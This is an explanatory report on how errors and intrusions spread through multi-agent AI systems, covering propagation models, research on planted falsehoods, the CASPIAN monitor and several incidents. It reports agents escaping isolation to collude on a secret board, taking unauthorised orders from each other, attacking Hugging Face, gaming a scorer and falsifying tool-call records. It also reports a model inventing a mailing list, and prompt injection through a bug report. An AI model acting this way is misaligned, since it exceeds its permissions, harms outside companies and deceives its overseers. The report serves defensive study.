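If a check after every step repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the 20-step chain succeeds about 82% of the time. This assumes that the check never spoils a correct result. If it repairs a share *r* of errors but spoils a share *h* of correct results, each step succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is the probability that the step is correct before the check. With a check that repairs 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct results, the chain succeeds only about 56% of the time. If the check spoils a little over 4%, the chain would succeed just as often without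 it, because correct results are far more common than errors.

As with repeated attacks on one agent, the steps are often not independent, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half the invoices are clean and never cause an error, while the other half are bad scans on which each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average is still 95% per step, but about 56% of the jobs succeed, rather than the 36% the formula gives, because the errors are concentrated in the bad scans. The formula underestimates success in this case, but it can also overestimate how much checks help, because the checker may misread the same scans as the agent. A checker that repairs 80% of errors on average may repair hardly any on the worst documents.

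The formula also assumes that every step matters and that no agent fixes its own mistakes. It applies equally to a long task that one agent does alone. It gives the chance that an error occurs at some step, but not how far that error spreads.

### When one output has several readers

How far an error spreads depends on how many agents read each output and how often they accept a wrong one. Let *R* be the average number of agents that each wrong output misleads. The first error misleads *R* agents on average, their outputs mislead *R*² more, and so on. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

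If *R* is below 1, the error eventually stops spreading, and the average total number of wrong outputs, including the first, is 1/(1 − *R*). This average is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number grows until few agents are left to mislead, although an error may still die out early by chance. When *R* is 1.5, one error leads to an average total of about 21 wrong outputs after five rounds.

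Small changes matter most near the threshold. If four agents read each output and each accepts an error 20% of the time, *R* is 0.8. At 30%, *R* is 1.2. A company can lower *R* by sending each output to fewer agents or by making the agents check more of what they receive.

When all the agents that read an error use the same model, they may accept or reject it together. The average, *R*, does not show this risk. An *R* of 0.8 could mean that an error misleads none of the four agents four times out of five, and all of them the fifth time.

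In a straight chain, only one step reads each output, so *R* cannot exceed 1, but a stored record can be read many times. The Harmon invoice passed through a short chain, but one wrong account number led to three wrong payments because the payments agent read the same record three times. A later invoice showing Harmon Tools' real account prevented more.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar threshold for networks in which agents exchange messages repeatedly. The number of agents relying on a falsehood should grow at first if *βρ*/*δ* is above 1. *β* is the chance that one agent's message leads a reader to rely on the falsehood, *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents, *ρ* is 4 if every agent reads every other agent's messages, and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator.

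The threshold is a poor guide to one-way chains. *ρ* is always zero in these chains because no message returns to an earlier agent, so under the formula any falsehood should fade. But when Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless code word in a chain of five agents, it reached 92% of them on average. An error can do damage in a chain without multiplying, as long as it survives until the last step. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

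### A false notice in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues also experimented with a falsehood that mattered to the task. They used six frameworks (software kits for connecting agents) to build small teams with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. They planted an out-of-date notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

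In five of the six frameworks, every agent did so in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, the average was 89%. The notice spread through chains one agent at a time, but when a coordinator accepted it, it spread to all the workers at once. In group chats, where every agent reads every message, it reached everyone by the third message. Reviewers did not reliably stop it.

In teams with a coordinator, how far a falsehood spread depended heavily on which agent had it first. In the LangGraph framework, a falsehood planted with the coordinator reached 100% of the agents, compared with 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A company that can make only a few careful checks should therefore check the coordinator's output.

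Early correction helped too. When the researchers intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with almost four when they intervened at the sixth. These averages measure how much work needs redoing, not whether agents become harder to correct over time.

Models are trained to follow their standing instructions, so these results are less alarming than they look. The experiment is closer to a company forgetting to update a policy in an agent's instructions than to an agent misreading an invoice halfway through a job. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs, and often in none, for almost every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 47%. Claims disguised by an attacker reached it much more often.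 The two experiments also measured different things, since an agent can believe a falsehood that never affects the finished work.

As a remedy, the researchers built a checker that reads every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with those it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the agent for correction. In tests with plain and disguised falsehoods, the final result stayed clean in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict the checker was, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used more than four times as many tokens per clean result as self-review. The checker could also use a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tests, and few companies will have one so well suited to their work.

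The checker's power to block messages was essential. Without it, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence. A rival system went too far by blocking whole messages. It kept 79% of results clean, but only 11% of runs ended in a result that was both clean and usable.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools. The cheating was a way of working rather than a false fact, but it too spread without an outside attacker.

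### How many errors later agents repair

The 80% repair rate in the earlier calculation is optimistic for a chain of language models. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked through the question, and a critic reviewed both. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations. Because the right answers were known, Barrak could see where each error began and whether a later agent fixed it.

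Across all eight combinations, the planners gave 901 wrong answers, and the chains finished with about 692. The executor and critic therefore reduced errors by only 23%, net of the new ones they introduced. The reduction was about 40% for exam-style questions and coding problems but only 9% for logic puzzles. If the check in the earlier 20-step example repaired 23% of errors, the chain would succeed about 46% of the time instead of 82%.

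Some reviewers fixed wrong answers but also made correct ones wrong. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 3.04% and a harm rate of 1.90%. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reviewer. On the exam-style questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answer was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. A company with one strong model and two weaker ones would do well to put the strong one first in a chain like this.

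Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that agents repaired more mistakes in a different kind of task. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten subjects, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support, so a lower score is better.

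In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next, and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as unchanged and 7% as worse. So errors can be corrected or weakened along a chain, at least when every agent still has the original question.

Despite this improvement, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted or changed claims that had been right. A single agent that could look up documents was more accurate, at 0.815, but its score for unsupported claims, 0.352, was worse than the chain's.

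The order of the models may also have skewed the comparison. The published averages are exactly what they would be if GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always came last in the three-agent chains. LLaMA might make fewer unsupported claims in any position. A separate test of all six orders suggests that this explains only part of the fall. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it came first and about 0.33 when it came last, so seeing other agents' work seems to have helped.

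In that test the last model influenced the score most, whereas Barrak found that the first model did, probably because the tasks differed. Barrak's agents chose a letter, and later agents mostly kept the letter they were given. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents rewrote the whole answer, so the last one had more control over the result. The mailbox agent's work is closer to Barrak's task. Once it has filled in a supplier's name, later agents are likely to keep that name.

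### What structured handoffs can catch

Structured handoffs, such as the form that the mailbox agent fills in for each invoice, are particularly good at catching missing information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't say where the contractor lives or which class to book. The booking agent usually deals with executives, so it books a business-class flight from the head office's city. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked.

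Barrak compared simple chains with ones that used structured handoffs. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 36. The biggest gains came on coding problems, where three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 61% to 98%. However, the difference was less than four points either way in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and structure hardly helped on the logic puzzles.

Barrak's results don't show how much of the gain came from the format, because the critic in the structured chain saw both earlier answers, while each agent in the simple chain received only the question and the current answer. The structured chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer, with typical waits of 20 to 25 seconds in the heavier set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was about as good as the best chains. It scored 92.4% on the exam-style questions, compared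 with 93.5% for three copies of it in a structured chain, and 99.2% on the coding problems either way. A company should first find out whether one good model can do the job. Reid and colleagues similarly advise against using an autonomous agent where a fixed workflow would be enough.

Structured handoffs address a common type of failure, poor coordination between agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,600 records of agents working together and identified 14 kinds of failure. Xie and colleagues summarise these in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the finished task. According to Reid and colleagues, roughly a third of the failures came from poor coordination. Agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, strayed from the task, or acted against their own stated reasoning.

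A form helps with withheld information and unasked questions, but it can't make an agent follow its own reasoning. These categories also don't measure how many failures were cascades, since an agent can withhold information without a later step relying on the incomplete information.

A form also accepts a wrong value if it fits the field. "Harmon Tools" is a real supplier, so the supplier field would accept it even where another supplier was meant. The company would need a rule about the content as well. For example, a simple program with no language model could hold any change that gives one supplier an account number already on file for another. This would have stopped the Harmon error before any money moved.

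### Why a second model may miss the same error

Companies often respond to unreliable agents by adding another agent to check them. This works best when the two make unrelated errors, but models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

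Suppose one model misreads 50 of 1,000 invoices. A second model reads all 1,000 separately, and a program sends every disagreement to a clerk. If the second model also had a 5% error rate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would misread only two or three of those 50 invoices, and one or two would get through because both models made the same error. But the same invoices are probably hard for both models. If the second model misreads half of the 50, and 60% of those errors match, then 15 wrong invoices get through. The check still catches 35, which may well be worth the money, but agreement between the two models doesn't prove that they read an invoice correctly.

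The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong at once, which depends on the models and the task. A company can measure this by testing both models on old invoices with known answers.

The second model may also change a correct answer because it sees the first model's. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can turn into deference to the other agents, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. They recommend hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, changing the order in which agents speak, and adding an agent whose job is to disagree. Barrak's executor saw the planner's answer before starting work, which may be one reason so many errors survived.

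Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, and Reid and colleagues recommend it, especially when one model checks another. But the evidence that it helps is weak. Kim and colleagues found high agreement across a large collection of models, not just among copies of one. In Barrak's structured chains, a mix with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, Claude Sonnet 4 second and GPT-4o last was cheaper than three copies of Gemini but never more accurate. On the logic puzzles, the mix scored 83.8% and the three copies scored 85.2%. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one for variety can reduce accuracy more than the variety improves it.

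### The contact list that never existed

Agents from different companies believed the same false claim in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents share a group chat and each have their own computer, email and memory. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco for a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as a request to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

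The four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had contacted.

Reid and colleagues argue that the file made the falsehood much harder to correct, because it looked like evidence and each agent that found it took it as confirmation. AI Digest adds that agents tended to accept o3's inventions and write them into their own memories. The error could then survive from one day to the next without anyone repeating it. However, the agents did not believe and act on everything they received, and they ignored artwork that Gemini had emailed to all of them.

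The accounts differ on how the search ended. Reid and colleagues say that a person stepped in, while AI Digest says that the agents gave up after four days and recognised that the list had never existed. If AI Digest is right, the agents corrected their own mistake, though slowly.

The damage was modest. The agents ran for two hours a day, so each lost about eight hours, and 23 people still came to the event. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for the spread, but warns that the Village shows what can happen, not how often it does. Only one copy of each model was running, and its accumulated memories may have influenced it. Newer models did better. By late 2025, GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 had, and the organisers had removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

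Sharing information also sometimes helped the agents. When they competed to play the most games, they told each other which ones they were winning. Tekofsky reports that agents that copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. A company that cut all communication between its agents would lose such benefits.

A better precaution is to record where each piece of information came from. Reid and colleagues recommend using different labels for files that an agent has generated and files that someone has verified. A label showing that Sonnet had created the mailing list just after o3 asked for it might have made the other agents less likely to rely on it, and a program that counted the addresses in the list would have found none.

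Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final result against the original task, because each agent can do its own part properly without the combined result being what the user wanted. In the Harmon case, the company could compare every transfer with its invoice before sending the money. Each Harmon Tools invoice shows that firm's account, but the transfer shows another, so a clerk would see the difference on the first of the three payments.

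Such a check needs something reliable to compare the results with. Barrak had the right answers to every question, and he points out that a company usually won't. A company can check payments against invoices or purchase orders, and it can run tests on computer code. For a market analysis, the only comparison may be another model's assessment, and that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

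## How an intrusion spreads between connected agents and companies

Comparing account numbers would have caught the misdirected Harmon payments, but it fails if the fraudster also forges the invoice. If the fake invoice and the altered supplier file show the same account number, the transfer matches both and no clerk has a reason to look at it.

An attacker can reach more agents than an accidental error typically would, because the attacker can choose where to start. At the rates Xie and colleagues measured in LangGraph teams, an accidental error equally likely to start with the coordinator or any of four workers would reach about 28% of the agents on average. An attacker who can get text to the coordinator can expect to reach all of them.

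An attacker can also learn what a check misses. A check that repairs 80% of accidental errors may then stop none of the attacker's messages. Tests on accidental errors are therefore a poor guide to how far a deliberate fault will spread once an attacker has found a way in.

### Routes from one agent to the next

An intrusion spreads most directly through messages between agents. Jing and colleagues describe research in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others during normal work. They trace this to agents that trust messages from other agents by default. The supplier-records agent made this mistake when it accepted the mailbox agent's note that someone had verified the new bank details.

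The same text can last much longer in shared memory and files. An agent may save a planted note in one job and act on it weeks later, and any other agent that opens the file may act on it too. Jing and colleagues warn that shared memory makes the damage much harder to undo. The company has to find the planted note and then check whatever the agents wrote after reading it. If a planted note stayed in the manufacturer's files for two weeks, that could mean reviewing about 2,500 invoices.

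An intruder with a shared credential can use it directly, without manipulating a model. If the manufacturer's four agents all used one service account, an intruder who stole the mailbox agent's token could schedule transfers with it. Separate accounts would limit the intruder to reading invoices and creating records.

Intrusions spread between companies through shared tools and suppliers. A supplier may hold access tokens for hundreds of customers, or it may send them all the same software update, as the makers of the fake Postmark package did.

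Better models help against intrusions that spread through messages and memory, where an agent has to act on the planted text, but not against those that spread through a stolen token or a malicious update. It is therefore worth asking of any real incident whether an agent's own decisions helped spread the intrusion.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to their own systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records, and Drift uses an access token for each connection. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group and its incident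 response firm, Mandiant.

According to The Record, Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as compromised.

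Google told The Hacker News (2025) it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. The true total probably lies between these figures, because the first includes companies the intruder could have reached and the second omits victims that had not spoken publicly.

In this case, the intruder's access spread through a supplier that held tokens for many customers. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Drift's model made a bad decision or took part. A web form with the same connections to Salesforce would have exposed customers in the same way. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. Salesloft has an interest in saying so, and CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or moved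 from there to the cloud environment.

The thefts could still have set off an older kind of cascade, in which credentials found in each victim's data give access to further systems without any agent being involved. Larsen and colleagues believe that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials, and they saw the intruder search the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Companies often have such secrets in their customer records because someone pasted them into a support request.

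### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to communicate, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

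OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

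Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They didn't need this information, because they could already produce the string of text. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version did not.

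The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, as Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reported in late July. Wijk and colleagues say Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

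In this case the agents' own decisions clearly spread the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly. In their chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group, and they generally tended to help other agents.

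Agents also took orders from each other. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. This resembles a confused deputy, except that the agent giving the order had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the agent receiving it.

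Some agents refused. A few left the board after calling the activity unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected. These refusals slowed particular actions but did not stop the attack.

It's less clear how much of this behavior spread from agent to agent and how much had a common cause. The agents that drove the attack were mostly copies of one internal model working on similar impossible tasks, so many might have misbehaved without hearing from each other. An earlier episode suggests that both explanations are partly right. Agents had used a similar board since May. In early July, OpenAI's security team accidentally wiped it while repairing an outage. After testing resumed, agents set up a new one by 8 July. Removing the board once was not enough, because the model still tended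 to create one. However, the board also made the group much more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some sacrificed their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that hid something important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the evidence by making at least one tool call look like a different one, apparently as small tests. A company that investigates an incident by reading its harness's records, as it would have to in the procurement case,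 needs to keep those records where agents cannot change them.

The incident is weak evidence of what an ordinary office agent would do. OpenAI had told these agents to hack, let them work for an unusually long time and left off many of the safeguards that its products have. In a test designed after the incident, the instructions and harness from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran that test itself, but a reduction is plausible.

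### A bug report that led to an unauthorised release

From December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands there.

The agent had little access to Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with the process that released new versions each night, and that process had the credentials for publishing them. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a bug report and use it to get from the agent to the release process without breaking the limits on the agent's account.

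Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, an outsider used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

That version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline says OpenClaw is harmless and that nobody took user data, and the AI Incident Database lists no evidence that user data was exposed. But the outsider could just as easily have added malicious code.

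A planted instruction led to control of a machine, then to a publishing token, and finally to an update sent to thousands of computers. The agent's decision mattered only in the first step, and ordinary software spread the intrusion after that. Even the first step is partly an inference. Cline confirms the flaw, the exposed token and the unauthorised release, but describes the planted instruction as something an attacker could do and does not identify who used the token. The AI Incident Database accordingly says that someone "reportedly" exploited the agent.

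Cline removed the agent and stopped using long-lived tokens for that program. It also now tests whether cancelled credentials still work, which would have exposed the mistake the day it happened.

### Detecting spread across a system

In each of these cases, a person watching only one agent or account could have missed the larger pattern. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that monitors a whole group of agents for a change in how they influence each other, rather than for suspicious text.

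After each turn, CASPIAN estimates the influence between every pair of agents that can affect each other, separately for messages, shared memory, tools and the way agents carry out their steps. Agent A influences agent B if A's activity makes B's next action easier to predict than it would be from B's history alone. The formula is *I*(*u*; *v* | *h*), where *u* summarises what came from A, *v* summarises B's response, *h* summarises B's past behaviour and *I* measures how much *u* reveals about *v* once *h* is known. If B would have done the same thing whatever A wrote, the influence is zero.

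CASPIAN combines these estimates into a table with one row and one column for each agent. It uses the table to calculate the strengths of the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, and the gap between them, *g* = 1 − *λ*₂/*λ*₁. When one pattern dominates, *g* is close to 1 and a disturbance should fade. As *g* approaches 0, the patterns reinforce each other and the disturbance is more likely to persist.

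The program detects a possible attack when *λ*₁ and the total influence are rising while *g* is falling. It raises an alarm immediately if strong links form a path through the group and the pattern has either changed abruptly or spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits for 1/*g* turns, rounded up (four turns if *g* is 0.25), and checks whether the signs have persisted for at least half of them. The wait helps to distinguish an attack from a short burst of normal teamwork.

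In the published formula, CASPIAN first rescales the table by each agent's outgoing and incoming influence. If these are the row and column totals, *λ*₁ stays at almost exactly 1 and can hardly rise. The program presumably does something slightly different from the formula, so a company that wants to use the method should check the code.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each in four agent frameworks. With the alarm set so that it went off in 5% of harmless runs, the program detected 79% of attacks overall, and 74% within five turns of the attacker's first input. In the AutoGen framework, it did considerably better than the alternatives at the same rate of false alarms:

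| Method | What it examines | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Language model as judge | The last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| BlindGuard | The network of messages between agents | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| Language model as judge | The whole record, after the run | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| CASPIAN | Influence through all four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% |

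When the researchers limited CASPIAN to messages, its overall detection rate fell from 79% to 61%. Companies that read their agents' messages but ignore shared files and tool results would probably miss many attacks too.

A false alarm rate of 5% is high for everyday use. If a company ran 1,000 agent jobs a day and one of them was under attack, it would get about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 64 would be real. This problem is easy to overlook in the laboratory results because more than three-quarters of the test scenarios were attacks.

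On average, CASPIAN confirmed a cascade 1.5 to 2.7 turns after it began, depending on the framework and the set of attacks. This might be soon enough to cancel a scheduled bank transfer, but it may be too late to stop an email, which an agent can send in a single turn. Once the program had detected a cascade, it correctly identified the agent where it started in 73% to 86% of cases, so an investigator would usually begin in the right place. It correctly identified all three key agents (the origin, the main relay and the one that most amplified the attack) in only 33% to 51% of cases.

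CASPIAN also needs detailed records from every channel, and Venkatesh and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it. That is a serious omission, because other published defences did badly against adaptive attackers. The program starts from a map of which agents can influence each other, and that map would have shown no links between OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents. CASPIAN would not have helped against the Drift thefts either, because the intruder used the tokens directly and no customer could see the other customers' records.

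In several real incidents, companies missed simpler warnings or failed to act on them promptly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what these signs meant. Cline had Khan's report for 39 days before acting on it.

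OpenAI also had a system that monitors chains of thought, but was not running it on the hacking tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI refined its monitoring knowing what had happened, so the claim may be too favourable. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

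### How new the threat is

Security specialists disagree about whether agents have created a new kind of threat. Sophos, which sells security products, argues that an intruder's techniques are the same whether a person or an agent uses them. Sophos describes tests in which Claude was given a hacking exercise and told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems as if they belonged to the exercise. Claude got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and services that required no login, and none of the attacks needed a previously unknown flaw.

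A breach at WorkOS, which makes software infrastructure for developers, supports this view. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a researcher told WorkOS that an agent had escaped from a security test and taken customer records from an internal sales tool. WorkOS listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in. Five days after the first known access, it found the breach by noticing an unusual number of database queries, and then removed public access to the tool. A human attacker could have used the same gaps and been detected in the same way.

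Other reports from autumn 2026 describe old methods used with new tools. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and used it to reach personal data. If that account is right, the agent did the work of a capable intruder, but it still began with a successful login. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals were stealing tokens for AI services and using AI to speed up their attacks.

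The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence on the other side. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Unlike stolen passwords, the agents in this incident recruited each other, divided up the work and continued after individual agents had stopped.

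Ordinary controls could have prevented the harm in these cases. Better protection for Drift's tokens would have prevented the thefts from its customers. WorkOS could have closed its sales tool to the public. Cline could have stopped the unauthorised release by deleting the right token on 9 February, although a faster attacker would have used the token before then.

In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, an ordinary control might have delayed the agents without stopping them. They used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and cancelling those would have removed one way in. But they also found and exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and hundreds of them were looking for other ways in.

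These cases are famous incidents, not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of all losses comes from stolen credentials. Still, the Drift thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations, far more than the July incident is known to have reached. For most companies in 2026, protecting tokens and removing unnecessary access is probably the best place to start. These steps won't protect them from a confused agent that uses its own valid access, as the supplier-records agent did.

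A company must also know that a credential exists before it can cancel it. After deleting the wrong token, Cline's staff checked the management page for their publishing account. The page listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

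## Whether agents outnumber people, and what is being counted

Security companies warn that keeping track of credentials is getting harder because agents already outnumber people many times over. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports an average of 79 AI agent identities for every human in an organisation. At that ratio, a company with 5,000 staff would have 395,000 agent identities. But a Salesforce survey, *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), found an average of 12 agents per organisation.

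The two surveys counted different things, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

### Five ways to count the same workflow

People use "agent" for several things that a company might count. An agent design is the combination of model, instructions and tools that a developer sets up once. An agent identity is an account or other credentialed identity that the company gives an agent. A machine identity, which some security companies call a non-human identity, is any credentialed identity that does not belong to a person, so the term covers service accounts, certificates and ordinary programs as well as agents. A company can also count the running instances of its agents, or the sub-agents that those instances start, which often run for only a few minutes.

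Suppose ten people work in the manufacturer's accounts department, which handles 5,000 invoices a month with its four agents. Each agent has a service account and a token for every application it uses, and the four agents have ten tokens in total. They run on two servers, each with a certificate. For each invoice, the harness starts a new instance of each of the mailbox, matching and payments agents, and each instance works for about a minute. The matching agent also starts two sub-agents, one to read the order and one to read the delivery note.

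| Unit | Total | Per employee in the department |
|---|---|---|
| Agent designs | 4 | 0.4 |
| Agent identities | 4 | 0.4 |
| Machine identities (accounts, tokens and certificates) | 16 | 1.6 |
| Main instances started in a month | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Main instances running at a typical moment in office hours | 1 or 2 | Less than 0.2 |
| Sub-agents started in a month | 10,000 | 1,000 |

So the same department has either fewer than one agent for every two employees or 1,500 agents per employee. The total also depends on how the company issues accounts. It would create 15,000 agent identities a month if every main instance had its own, and none if all four agents used the finance manager's login, even though the agents would do the same work.

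A security team needs the number of agent designs to plan its reviews, and the number of identities to know how many credentials it must protect and eventually cancel. The number of instances helps it estimate how often an agent will read hostile content. A ratio of agents to people means little unless readers know which of these was counted.

### Two surveys by the same research firm

The market research firm Vanson Bourne ran both surveys. Its survey for Palo Alto Networks covered 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries and territories in March and April 2026. Their organisations had an average of 109 machine identities per human, including the 79 agent identities. Palo Alto Networks sells software for finding and controlling such identities, and its report ends by introducing that software.

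Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders for Salesforce in October and November 2025, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Salesforce sells agents and software for connecting and managing them, so it benefits from showing that agents are common and hard to coordinate. It defined agents as AI that can understand language, reason about goals, make decisions and carry out tasks on its own. One of its examples was a virtual assistant that handles complex support cases from start to finish. A company would normally count such an assistant as one agent, however many customers it was talking to.

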